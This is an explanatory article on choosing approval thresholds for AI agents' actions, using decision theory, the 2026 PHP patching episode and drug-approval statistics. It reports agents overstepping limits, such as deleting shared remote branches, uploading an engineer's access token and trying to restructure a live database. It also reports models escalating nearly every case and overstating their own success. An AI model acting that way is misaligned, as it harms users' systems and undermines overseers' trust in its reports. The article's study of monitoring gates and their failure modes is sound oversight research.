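# Setting AI oversight thresholds when both delay and error cause harm

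## What is an approval threshold, and how can it do harm in both directions?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, changing files or sending payments. Many agents work behind a gate, which holds a proposed action until a person or an automated check allows it. Nobody wants to inspect everything an agent does, so whoever runs the gate needs a rule for which actions to stop. An approval threshold is one such rule. It sets the estimated probability of harm above which an action goes to a reviewer instead of running. Sending an action to the reviewer is called escalating it.

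Designers seldom write the threshold down as a number. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks its user by default before it runs a command or modifies a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a classifier, here a language model, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. Reading and searching files needs no check, because neither changes anything. Edits inside the project folder also skip the check, since the user can review them later in the version history. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier. Its first stage is instructed to "err on the side of blocking", which is a vague threshold.

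People who answer permission prompts also apply thresholds. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about runtime permission requests, which appear while an agent is working on a task. The practitioners' decisions depended on the action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how familiar they were with the agent, and the environment the agent was running in. So they might approve a command on a test machine but reject it on a live one.

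A proposed action has four possible outcomes: it runs at once, a reviewer approves it, a reviewer refuses it, or it waits. Every escalated action waits at least a moment for an answer, but waiting needs to be counted separately because the answer may come too late to be useful, or never. Anthropic's system, for instance, passes the matter to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. If the agent is running in the background with no user to ask, the program stops.

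### A maintenance agent and its two errors

Suppose a company has an AI agent maintain its web servers. The agent installs security patches (updates that fix flaws an attacker could use), restarts servers and deletes old data. A patch may clash with other software and take the site down, but without it the flaw remains. Deleting data may remove records that someone still needed, but if nobody clears the disk, it eventually fills up and the server stops.

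Wrongful approval means letting a harmful action through. Anthropic keeps an internal log of harmful things its agents have done or tried to do. One agent, asked to clean up old branches (parallel copies of a code base), issued a command to delete the shared remote ones, though the user may have meant only those on the local machine. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes all three incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agents were trying to help but went further than the user intended.

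A wrongful refusal stops a good action, and the harm it does depends on what happens next. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a harmless command, the agent is told why and usually finds another way, so Anthropic counts the harm as a single retry. But the maintenance agent may have no other way to fix the vulnerability. If the reviewer rejects a sound patch, the server stays exposed until somebody raises the matter again.

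The number of each type of error a gate makes depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all proposed actions that are harmful. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions in a month and 20 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. An automated check stops 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the good ones. It catches 18 harmful actions and misses two. It also stops about 100 good ones, more than five for each harmful one it catches. If only two of the 10,000 were harmful, the same check, with the same error rates, would stop over 50 good actions for each harmful one.

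Real base rates for harmful actions are hard to find. Users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic, but the other 7% is not an estimate of harm, because people reject actions for many reasons and tired reviewers approve some they have not read. Anthropic also tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work and on 52 real cases of overreach. Dividing 52 by 10,000 would not give a base rate either, because Anthropic gathered the 52 cases separately, from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. We can conclude at most that such cases are difficult to collect.

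### Why delay is a cost of its own

Harm from delay builds up while a good action waits for a decision, even if the decision is right. A reviewer who never makes a mistake might approve all 300 sound patches that the maintenance agent proposes in a month, each after an average wait of ten hours. An audit of the decisions would find nothing wrong, but the company's security holes would have stayed open for a total of 3,000 hours longer than if the patches had run at once. If each of those hours carries a one in 10,000 chance of a break-in, the expected number of break-ins is 0.3 a month, or roughly one every three months.

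Better judgement does not remove this cost, and it may add to it if the reviewer judges better by reading more slowly. A low base rate adds to it as well. When nearly every action in the queue is good, nearly all of the waiting falls on good actions. (A harmful action does no damage while it waits.)

The harm from an hour's delay varies widely between tasks. Waiting another week to delete old data costs only the storage. A patch for a vulnerability that attackers already know about may be needed within hours, and approving it after a break-in is little better than refusing it. A single threshold for everything the agent does would therefore work poorly, because the right level depends on how the harm of letting an action run compares with the harm of stopping or delaying it.

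### The PHP patches of October 2026

In the autumn of 2026, human decision-makers faced the patching dilemma on a very large scale. PHP is a free programming language that runs most of the world's websites. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how fear of shipping a bad fix had already delayed the repair of one of the flaws. A developer found the first signs of it in 2024 while fixing another problem identified by an outside audit. The security team developed several competing fixes, but each risked breaking existing programs, opening new ways to crash a server, or forcing changes on many outside extensions. The team worked by consensus, struggled to choose, and feared the repercussions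 of choosing wrongly. Work stalled and restarted over months. The Foundation, a nonprofit that pays for much of PHP's development, calls the delay a "structural failure" and blames both the decision process and a lack of resources. The team has since begun moving to majority decisions.

The delay seemed to do little harm while it lasted, because nobody knew of a way to turn the flaw into a working attack. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported one, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. Waiting for the patch became much more dangerous, although the patch was no riskier than before. An estimate of the harm from delay can go out of date overnight, and AI tools that find security flaws make this more likely.

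Ten more weeks passed before the release, and part of that delay was deliberate. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes a coordinated effort to get the fix to the biggest web hosts before publication showed attackers where to look, and credits that secrecy with probably preventing many break-ins. The delay also carried a risk. *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that Amazon had detected an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public.

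After the release, the decision passed to everyone who ran a website. Cybersecurity agencies told them to update immediately or go offline until they could. The Dutch cybersecurity agency took its own site down, and the operator of Wikipedia took down some of its systems. Going offline avoids the risks of both a hurried patch and an unpatched flaw, but it guarantees a loss of service. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), other operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had installed. An instant approval would not have saved them those hours, so an approval gate may be responsible for only part of a delay.

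The damage from late patching seems to have been smaller than many people expected. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported mass activity by attackers soon after the release, but Amazon could not say whether the attempts it had seen would have worked against real websites. By 30 October, according to Whittaker, no initial wave of mass hacks had come, though millions of websites and servers remained unpatched. Whittaker thinks this was partly luck, since the two bugs were hard to exploit.

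The fear of a wrong fix was also reasonable. Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, reported on 19 November that the October repair was incomplete and that PHP's developers had to issue another. Two days before that report, the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost an internal network that its staff use for classified messages. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reported that the disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed it to the PHP patching, after which some systems did not restart as expected. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cited multiple sources for the same explanation.

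*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, links outages to AI more broadly. It says that AI tools uncover new security holes, organisations race to patch them before hackers arrive, and the rush can cause glitches of its own. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it explains the outages in these particular weeks. Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Apple all had outages that November, but the NSA's is the only failure in the report that a named official tied to patching flaws found by AI. Microsoft traced its own outage partly to a latent defect in a network fix that it had begun to deploy in the summer. Even the NSA case is better evidence that patches cause failures than that rushing them does, because the network went down 27 days after the October release, during what the agency described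 as scheduled routine maintenance.

### Why compare this with drug approval?

Approval gates for AI agents are new, and there is little record of what followed from their decisions. Drug regulators have run a gate for decades, holding each medicine back until the evidence satisfies them. Patients can die from a harmful drug that regulators approve, or from a disease that a rejected or delayed drug would have treated. Researchers have debated and measured both kinds of loss since the 1960s, including the "drug lag", the extra time that patients in one country wait for a medicine already on sale in another. The comparison is imperfect, because a regulator spends months on one drug, whereas a person supervising an agent may have a few seconds and a long queue. But wrong approvals, wrong refusals and delays can cause harm in both settings.

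Drug regulators and AI engineers use "false positive" for opposite mistakes. A drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug does not work. A false positive, or type I error, means rejecting that assumption when it is true. For the regulator, that means approving a bad drug. A system that blocks actions looks for danger, so a positive is an alarm and a false positive stops a good action. Anthropic uses the term in this second sense. Its false-positive rate is the share of benign actions the classifier blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions the classifier lets through.

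| Plain term | In drug regulation | In a system that blocks actions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approval: something harmful goes through | Type I error, false positive | False negative |
| Wrongful refusal: something good does not | Type II error, false negative | False positive |

The table has no row for harm from delay, because both sets of terms cover only whether a decision is right or wrong, not when it arrives. Anthropic's published results for its classifier likewise include both error rates but no waiting times.

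## How does the balance of harms set the threshold?

The usual method in decision theory for choosing between two risky options is to estimate the average cost of each and take the cheaper one. Whoever runs a gate must choose between letting an action run and escalating it, so comparing the two costs yields a threshold. The comparison needs five quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the action is harmful
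- *H*, the harm it does if it runs
- *r*, the cost of one review, which is mostly the reviewer's time
- *d*, the detection rate, or the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops among those the reviewer sees
- *K*, the expected cost that escalation puts on a good action, through delay and through the chance of a wrongful refusal

If the action runs without review, the expected cost is *pH*. If it goes to the reviewer, there are three costs to add up. The review itself costs *r*. The action may be harmful and the reviewer may miss it, which adds *p*(1 − *d*)*H*. Or the action may be good, which adds (1 − *p*)*K*. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

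*pH* > *r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*K*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*H* from both sides leaves *pdH* > *r* + (1 − *p*)*K*. In words, the harm that the reviewer prevents must be worth more than the review plus the burden on good actions. Collecting the terms in *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > (*r* + *K*) / (*dH* + *K*)

Suppose a bad security patch from the maintenance agent costs the company $10,000, and a review takes $5 of an engineer's time. As before, a sound patch waits ten hours on average, with a one in 10,000 chance of a break-in each hour. A break-in would cost $40,000, so the wait costs an average of $40. The reviewer also refuses 1% of sound patches, and each refusal leaves the flaw open for about five more days, at a cost of $500. That adds $5 per sound patch, so *K* is $45. If the reviewer catches every bad patch, the threshold is 50 / 10,045, or about 0.5%. At that level, the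 reviewer would see 199 sound patches for each bad one, and the reviews would just break even.

Other actions by the same agent have very different thresholds:

| Action and reviewer | *r* | *K* | *H* | *d* | Escalate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patch, perfect detection | $5 | $45 | $10,000 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Routine patch, weak detection | $5 | $45 | $10,000 | 13.6% | 3.6% |
| Urgent patch, perfect detection | $5 | $450 | $10,000 | 100% | 4.4% |
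| Deleting data with no backup, perfect detection | $5 | $1 | $100,000 | 100% | 0.006% |

The urgent patch has a higher threshold because waiting does ten times as much harm. Delaying the deletion does almost no harm, and nobody can undo the deletion, so the company should review it unless it is almost certainly safe. If *dH* is smaller than *r*, the threshold is above 100% and a review is never worthwhile, however risky the action looks.

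### What a weak reviewer changes

The 13.6% detection rate in the table comes from research on people who approve agents' actions. It raises the threshold for a routine patch about sevenfold, because a weak review costs as much as a good one and delays sound patches just as long, but prevents only about a seventh of the harm. The threshold marks only the point at which a review prevents enough harm to justify its cost and delay, so it rises even though a worse reviewer may seem to call for more caution.

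Running a patch with a 3% chance of being bad costs $300 on average, while escalating it to the weak reviewer costs about $308. Skipping the review saves $8 but still leaves an expected loss of $300. A reviewer who caught every bad patch would cut the total to about $49, so the company should be willing to pay up to $250 more per patch for a check that good. The high threshold is a reason to look for a better check, not evidence that the patch is safe to run.

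The company can also block the patch, which costs $500 if the patch was sound. For a patch with a 6% chance of being bad, blocking costs $470 on average, the weak review $566 and running it $600. The weak review is the cheapest of the three options only if the risk is between about 3.6% and 4.9%. With perfect detection, review is the cheapest from 0.5% to about 99%. If blocking a sound patch cost $300 instead of $500, the weak review would never be the best choice, and the company should run the safer patches and block the rest.

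However, a reviewer who approves without reading is quick. If a review cost $1 and *K* fell to $10, the threshold would be 0.8%, even with 13.6% detection. Such reviews might be cheap enough to keep, but they would still miss 86% of the bad patches.

Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to treat a patient, test first or do nothing. *The threshold model revisited* explains that two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, developed the standard model by asking at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. When an imperfect test is available, there are two thresholds instead of one. For a stable hospital patient with HIV and possible tuberculosis, De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023) put them at 8.2% and 97% in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. A doctor should test if the probability of tuberculosis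 is between those figures. Below that range even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above it even a negative result would not justify withholding it. A less accurate test is useful over a narrower range.

### Who estimates the probability of harm?

The rule takes *p* as known, but someone has to estimate it, often the agent itself. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied how language models make this judgement. Their rule is a special case of the one above. They assume that the human always gets the answer right, and that escalating incurs the same loss, *c_l*, whether or not the model was correct. Acting wrongly incurs a loss of *c_w*. This sets *d* to 1 and *K* to 0, which reduces the threshold to *r*/*H*. They state the rule in terms of the probability of being correct, so a model should escalate when that probability is below 1 − *c_l*/*c_w*. If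 a mistake is four times as bad as asking, the model should act only when it is at least 75% sure.

This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 99% of the patches it calls 99% safe turn out to be safe. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, a model that overrates its accuracy by ten percentage points will act when its real accuracy is only 65%. Acting then costs, on average, 1.4 times as much as asking.

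High-stakes actions leave much less room for error in the agent's estimate of safety. Under a 0.5% threshold, the patching agent should run a patch without review only if the patch is at least 99.5% likely to be safe. If the agent overrates safety by one percentage point, it will run patches with up to a 1.5% chance of harm, three times the threshold.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions, such as whether hotel guests cancelled, whether a lender approved a loan and whether readers found a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose between acting on it and escalating the case to a person. To separate a model's willingness to act from its confidence in its own predictions, the researchers told it how accurate a simple statistical rule had been on similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would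 escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means the model would probably escalate most cases even if it were always right. Neither model size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the basic prompt did not mention costs. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano could raise its threshold by almost 40 percentage points without anyone deciding to.

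When the researchers withheld the accuracy figures, the models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide errors in both directions. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the true 78%, but its estimates were as much as 38 points too low on loans and as much as 27 points too high on toxic comments.

Telling models how much worse a mistake is than escalating helped some more than others. When a mistake counted as four times as bad, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice between acting and escalating 62% of the time. Stating the ratio raised this to only 64%, and letting the model reason at length without the ratio made no difference, but doing both raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the ratio alone, and to 87% with the ratio and more reasoning.

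Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy figure, work out the expected cost of an error and compare it with the cost of asking. It then made almost no errors, even on film preferences, a task it had not trained on. Without the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84%, and to between 48% and 68% at the cost ratio of four. It made up a figure, usually one that was too high, and calculated correctly from it. The training taught the model to apply the rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. The tests also used yes-or-no predictions with known costs, and deployed agents seldom have either.

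Models are also overconfident on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of the time attempt 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked them how likely each solution was to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated an average 73% chance of success but succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded on 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded on 27%. Access to outside information may not fix this, since *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically make agents overconfident.

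Asking the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points. For GPT-5.2 Codex, a simple statistical correction of the original estimates worked much better. But correcting the average does not help separate good actions from bad ones. A model that answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated on these tasks, yet a threshold would treat all its solutions alike. After reviewing the finished work, the three models ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 51% to 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. Failing at a task also differs from doing harm, so an agent's record on task failure is weak evidence of how well it judges harm. Anyone who bases a threshold on an agent's own estimates should first check them against a log of what its past actions did.

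### A threshold that moves as the task proceeds

An agent learns more about its prospects as it works, so the best moment to ask may come partway through. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, analyses a small model that can hand its task to a larger one at any step. In the simplest version, the small model compares handing over now with finishing the job alone. It should hand over when its estimated chance of success is below

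*q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*

Here *q* is the larger model's chance of success, *γ* the penalty for handing over, *L* the penalty for a wrong final answer, *κ* the penalty for each further step and *T* − *t* the number of steps left. The threshold is lower when the larger model is less reliable, just as escalation is less worthwhile when the reviewer is weak. The threshold also falls as the task goes on, because finishing alone carries a smaller penalty when fewer steps remain. In Shaikh's main simulation, it falls from 83% to 75%.

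That version leaves out the evidence the small model could gain by continuing. When Shaikh worked backwards from the last step to find the best policy, the threshold was only 2% early in the task, rose slowly to 8%, then jumped to 75% at the end. One more step cost very little and brought new evidence, so waiting made sense unless the case was nearly hopeless. This policy got 96% of the simulated tasks right and handed over 40% of them, while the simple version got 93% right, handed over 68% and cost more.

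For an agent that takes actions, waiting for evidence makes sense only while nothing irreversible happens. The maintenance agent can read a patch's release notes, or try it on a test server, before deciding whether to ask. Once it has installed the patch on a live server, it is too late to ask whether it should. Asking later also delays the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes that delay in a model of an agent that is missing a piece of information, and derives a simple policy for a single task, which is to search until a set number of attempts have failed and then ask.

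Shaikh also tested the idea on real models, using 257 short programming problems. Handing over partway reached 75% accuracy with 30% less computation than waiting for the small model to finish. That test used a constant threshold, so the moving threshold has been tested only in simulations. In those simulations, the most serious problem was tasks on which the small model was wrong but appeared to be succeeding. When such cases made up 30% of its failures, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%. The small model also handed over less often, even though it needed more help. Shaikh concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule, which fits the results of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju.

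### Capping wrongful approvals instead

An expected-cost threshold requires assigning a numerical value to every outcome. The main alternative is to set a limit on wrongful approvals and refuse or delay as little as possible within that limit. Drug trials conventionally work this way, with a fixed cap on the chance of accepting a drug that has no effect.

*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes such a gate for agents that operate a phone. One model gives every proposed tap or swipe a risk score, and the user chooses a cap on the rate of harm, such as 1%. The system then tests each possible threshold on past actions that people or programs have labelled harmful or harmless. It counts the harmful actions that the threshold would have allowed, adds one to be cautious, and divides by the number of labelled actions plus one. It picks the loosest threshold that keeps the result under the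 cap. This method, called conformal risk control, guarantees that the average rate of harm stays within the cap even if the risk scores are badly calibrated. The guarantee assumes that future actions come from the same mix as the labelled ones, but an attacker or a software update can easily change that mix.

This method doesn't require an estimate of *H*, but the cap has to be chosen carefully. It limits harmful actions that run as a share of all *proposed* actions, so if the gate lets only half of proposals run, a 1% cap allows up to 2% of the actions that run to be harmful. If only 0.2% of proposals are harmful, as in the earlier maintenance agent example, a 1% cap has no effect and everything may run. A much stricter cap requires a lot of data. To promise no more than one harmful action in 10,000, the company would need at least 9,999 labelled actions, even if none of them were harmful.

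A cap on wrongful approvals does not limit wrongful refusals. On one public test of phone agents, the CORA gate caught 76% of the unsafe cases but raised false alarms on 54% of the safe ones. On a set of ordinary tasks that Feng and colleagues wrote themselves, its rate of needless intervention was only 0.4%. The rate of wrongful refusals under a given cap seems to depend heavily on what the agent is doing.

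Whether the cap applies to actions or to whole tasks also matters. Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, point out that one harmful step in a long task barely changes the share of harmful steps. In their tests on agents exposed to hidden instructions meant to hijack them, a gate kept the harmful share of steps under its cap, yet at three of four settings harm occurred in as many tasks as with no gate (13% at two of them and 23% at the other). Capping the share of harmed tasks fixed this, but at the strictest caps the gates stopped almost every task.

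Designers can also cap both kinds of error and let the cost of review vary. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about a whole population, such as whether too many of a system's outputs break a safety policy. Its procedure decides when a cheap AI judgement is enough and when to pay for a human one. In simulations, it cost up to 39% less than using only humans or only AI, whichever was cheaper. It suits auditing a gate better than ruling on a single action, because it draws one conclusion from many cases.

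### Can a large enough penalty replace a prohibition?

Besanson (2026) argues in *SARC* that some rules should not be weighed against potential gains. In the example, an agent can choose a safe action that earns nothing or a risky one that usually earns a gain, *G*. With a small probability, *ε*, the risky action instead breaks a rule and incurs a penalty, *M*. The risky action has the better average return whenever *ε* is less than *G*/(*G* + *M*). Raising the penalty lowers this limit, but no finite penalty brings it to zero, so the risky action still has the better average return if violations are rare enough.

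This is the escalation threshold in another form. If reviews are free and perfect, (*r* + *K*)/(*dH* + *K*) becomes *K*/(*H* + *K*), with the harm from holding up a good action in place of the gain. Every expected-cost rule behaves as Besanson describes. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the bad outcome is forbidden or just very harmful. A company that installs patches has already accepted some risk of a bad one, while a bank that must not send money to people under sanctions has not accepted any risk of doing so.

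Besanson's solution in the example is to forbid any action with a chance of violation above zero, a standard no patch could meet. Such a prohibition works better for rules that a program can check exactly, such as one that sends every purchase above €50,000 to a manager. In Besanson's simulation of 1,000 purchases, an exact check stopped all the forbidden ones. When the check missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, 3.7 forbidden purchases got through, compared with about 27 when the company reviewed purchases only afterwards. An absolute prohibition is therefore most useful when software can recognise the forbidden kind of action, and little help when the only sign of danger is a probability.

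### Irreversible harm and harm of unknown size

The case for a fixed limit is strongest when one mistake could end the company. Expected cost is an average, and averages are a good guide for a company that can absorb its losses. A company that goes bankrupt after one bad action does not get the savings from the good ones. Small risks also add up. An agent that takes 10,000 actions, each with a 0.01% chance of disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. The cost formula can allow for this if *H* includes everything the company would lose by closing, but people who assess actions one at a time may well leave that loss out.

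Refusing an action can also do irreversible harm. If the reviewer rejects a sound patch and an attacker then steals customers' records, nobody can make those records secret again. A cap on wrongful approvals leaves out this loss, whereas the expected-cost rule includes it in *K*. Irreversibility therefore favours a fixed limit only if waiting is much safer than acting, which is usually true for deleting data but often not for urgent patches.

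When the size of the harm is uncertain, the expected-cost rule uses the average harm, which may be far from the most likely harm. Suppose a bad patch usually costs $1,000 but has a 1% chance of costing $1 million. The average is about $11,000, and with perfect detection the threshold is 0.45%. Someone who used the typical $1,000 would set it at 4.8%. The company has probably never measured the chance of a million-dollar loss, but the threshold depends heavily on it. If that chance were 0.1%, the threshold would be 2.4%, and if it were 10%, the threshold would be about 0.05%, almost fifty times lower.

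Small mistakes in the threshold matter less than large ones. If the company sets it at 1% when 0.5% would be right, the worst patch it wrongly lets through costs about $50 more than a review would have. At 5%, the worst one costs about $450 more. An estimate of *H* within a factor of two is good enough, but a tenfold error is expensive. A fixed cap avoids estimating *H*, though choosing 1% over 0.1% still requires some view of how bad the harm is.

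Designers can combine the two approaches. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends escalating an action if the agent's confidence is too low, if the action is irreversible or if it would exceed a spending limit. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) first rules out every threshold that breaks a cap on risk, then weighs the remaining risk against the number of interventions. A similar order seems sensible for the maintenance agent. Designers would first prohibit the few things it must never do, then use expected harm to decide the rest. The list of prohibitions needs to stay short because a prohibition applies however much harm refusing causes.

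### Harm to other people, and costs with no common unit

The formula gives the right threshold for whoever bears the costs in it. The company pays for the reviewer's time, but a bad patch may mostly hurt its customers. If the company counts only a tenth of the $10,000 harm, its threshold for routine patches rises from 0.5% to 4.8%. Delay can also hurt customers, if attackers exploit a flaw before it is patched. If a regulator made the company pay only for harmful approvals, the threshold would be too low, and customers would be exposed to attacks for longer.

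Some harms are also hard to express in money. An hour of an engineer's time has a price, but a stranger's medical record has no obvious one. Calculated thresholds can differ widely from the judgement of experienced people. According to de Rooij and colleagues, expected-value calculations suggest treating certain patients for tuberculosis once the probability of disease reaches 2% or 3%, but most doctors say they would wait until it was 20% to 50%. The doctors' estimates of the separate risks were close to those in the research literature, so the difference arises when they combine those estimates.

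One explanation is that doctors think it worse to kill a patient with an unnecessary treatment than to let one die of an untreated disease. Engineers may likewise think it worse to approve a bad patch than to leave a server exposed. In a study of 28 health workers in Rwanda, adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the threshold from 2.8% to 11.9%, still far below the 52.5% the workers named directly. In a larger study in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, adding cost and regret did not raise the threshold. Regret might explain part of the gap, but the evidence is limited. It is also unclear whether a regulator or a company should correct for such feelings or respect them as a moral judgement.

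Working backwards from a threshold can help people who cannot agree on a price for the harm. With perfect detection, a threshold of *t* implies that *H* equals (*r* + *K*)/*t* − *K*. A company that reviews routine patches only when the risk is above 5% is valuing the harm from a bad patch at $955. Its managers may not know what an outage would cost, but they can probably tell whether $955 is too low.

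## Should the standard of proof fall as the stakes of refusal rise?

Drug regulators suit this kind of backward calculation because their usual threshold is public. To sell a new drug in the United States, a company normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a clinical trial whose result would be unlikely if the drug did nothing. "Unlikely" conventionally means a chance of 2.5% or less, whether the drug treats a mild complaint or pancreatic cancer. But refusing a good drug does far more harm when the patients are dying, and the expected-cost rule implies that the standard of proof should fall as that harm rises.

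### How a trial fixes its two error rates

In the standard design, half the patients receive the new drug and the other half a placebo or the existing treatment. Each half is an "arm" of the trial. Statisticians take the difference between the average results of the two arms and divide it by the amount such a difference typically varies by chance. They call the answer *Z* and compare it with a critical value they chose in advance.

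If the drug does nothing, *Z* is usually near zero, but it exceeds 1.96 by luck 2.5% of the time. A critical value of 1.96 therefore fixes the type I error rate, the chance of approving a useless drug, at 2.5%. This one-sided figure counts only lucky results in the drug's favour. A drug that works raises *Z*, and raises it more in a larger trial. The designers recruit enough patients to give a working drug an 80% or 90% chance of passing, which statisticians call the trial's power. The remaining 10% to 20% is the type II error rate, the chance of rejecting a drug that works.

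In a trial of fixed size, lowering one error rate raises the other. Recruiting more patients can lower both, but the trial then takes longer, and everyone outside it has to wait for the result.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, trace the conventional figures to industries outside medicine, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm than rejecting a good cancer drug. A uniform standard does have the clear advantage of being predictable. As Witold (2026) points out in *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials*, trials are expensive and can take many years, so drug companies want to know the rules before they start.

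UCLA Anderson Review's *FDA flexibility* reports that the FDA already accepts, case by case, a higher risk that drugs for seriously ill patients will not work, and then struggles to explain why the rules differ. But Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of a different statistical threshold in the published descriptions of the FDA's four programmes for speeding up drugs for serious conditions. The flexibility seems to come from how officials judge the results, and companies and patients cannot easily predict those judgements.

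### Putting a cost on each error

Montazerhodjat and Lo propose choosing the error rates by Bayesian decision analysis, which here means finding the trial with the lowest expected loss of health.

| | Cost if the FDA rejects the drug | Cost if the FDA approves it | Cost of the trial itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug does not work | 0 | *Nc*₁ | *nc*₁ |
| The drug works | *Nc*₂ | 0 | *nγNc*₂ |

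Here *N* is the number of people with the disease and *n* is the number of patients in each arm. The harm that side effects do to one patient on a useless drug is *c*₁, and the harm that the disease does to one patient under current treatment is *c*₂. If *p*₀ is the chance that the drug does not work, *p*₁ the chance that it does, and *α* and *β* the type I and type II error rates, the expected cost is

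*p*₀(*αNc*₁ + *nc*₁) + *p*₁(*βNc*₂ + *nγNc*₂)

The first bracket covers a useless drug. If the FDA approves it, everyone with the disease takes it and suffers the side effects. The *n* patients who took it in the trial have already suffered them. The second bracket covers a drug that works. If the FDA rejects it, everyone with the disease goes without it.

The last term is the harm from delay. Each extra patient in the trial delays the drug for everyone who has the disease, so Montazerhodjat and Lo add a fraction, *γ*, of the harm of rejecting the drug outright for each patient per arm. They set *γ* at 0.00004, so the delay from a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm does 4% as much harm as a rejection would.

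They estimate *c*₂ from a study of the burden of disease in the United States in 2010:

*c*₂ = (*D* + *YLD*) / (*D* + *N*)

*D* is the number of people the disease killed that year, and *YLD* is the number of years that people lived with disability because of it. The study weights each of those years by severity, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005, and the last phase of cancer without medication 0.519. Putting the figures for the adverse effects of medical treatment into the same formula gives a *c*₁ of 0.07, which Montazerhodjat and Lo use for every drug. They also assume that each drug has an even chance of working.

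For a trial of a given size, the best critical value is

*m*/2 − ln(*p*₁*c*₂ / *p*₀*c*₁) / *m*

where *m* is the average *Z* for a drug that works. If the drug has an even chance of working and the two errors are equally bad, this is halfway between zero and *m*. The worse the disease, the larger the logarithm and the lower the critical value. Pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71, about ten times *c*₁. The best trial has 1,027 patients in each arm, which makes *m* about 2.83. The critical value comes to just under 0.6 instead of 1.96, and a useless drug has a 27.9% chance of exceeding it.

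An equivalent rule is to approve the drug if, after the trial, the chance that it works is above *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). This threshold has the same form as the one for an agent's actions when reviews are free and perfect. It is 9% for pancreatic cancer and 58% for prostate cancer (with a severity of 0.05). A regulator who followed the rule would approve some pancreatic cancer drugs that probably do not work, because dying patients lose little by trying them.

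### What the calculation recommends

| Disease | Americans affected | Severity | Patients per arm | Best type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 98.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 98.7% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 185,000 | 0.27 | 1,633 | 8.1% | 98.5% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 8.9 million | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 98.4% |
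| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 98.2% |

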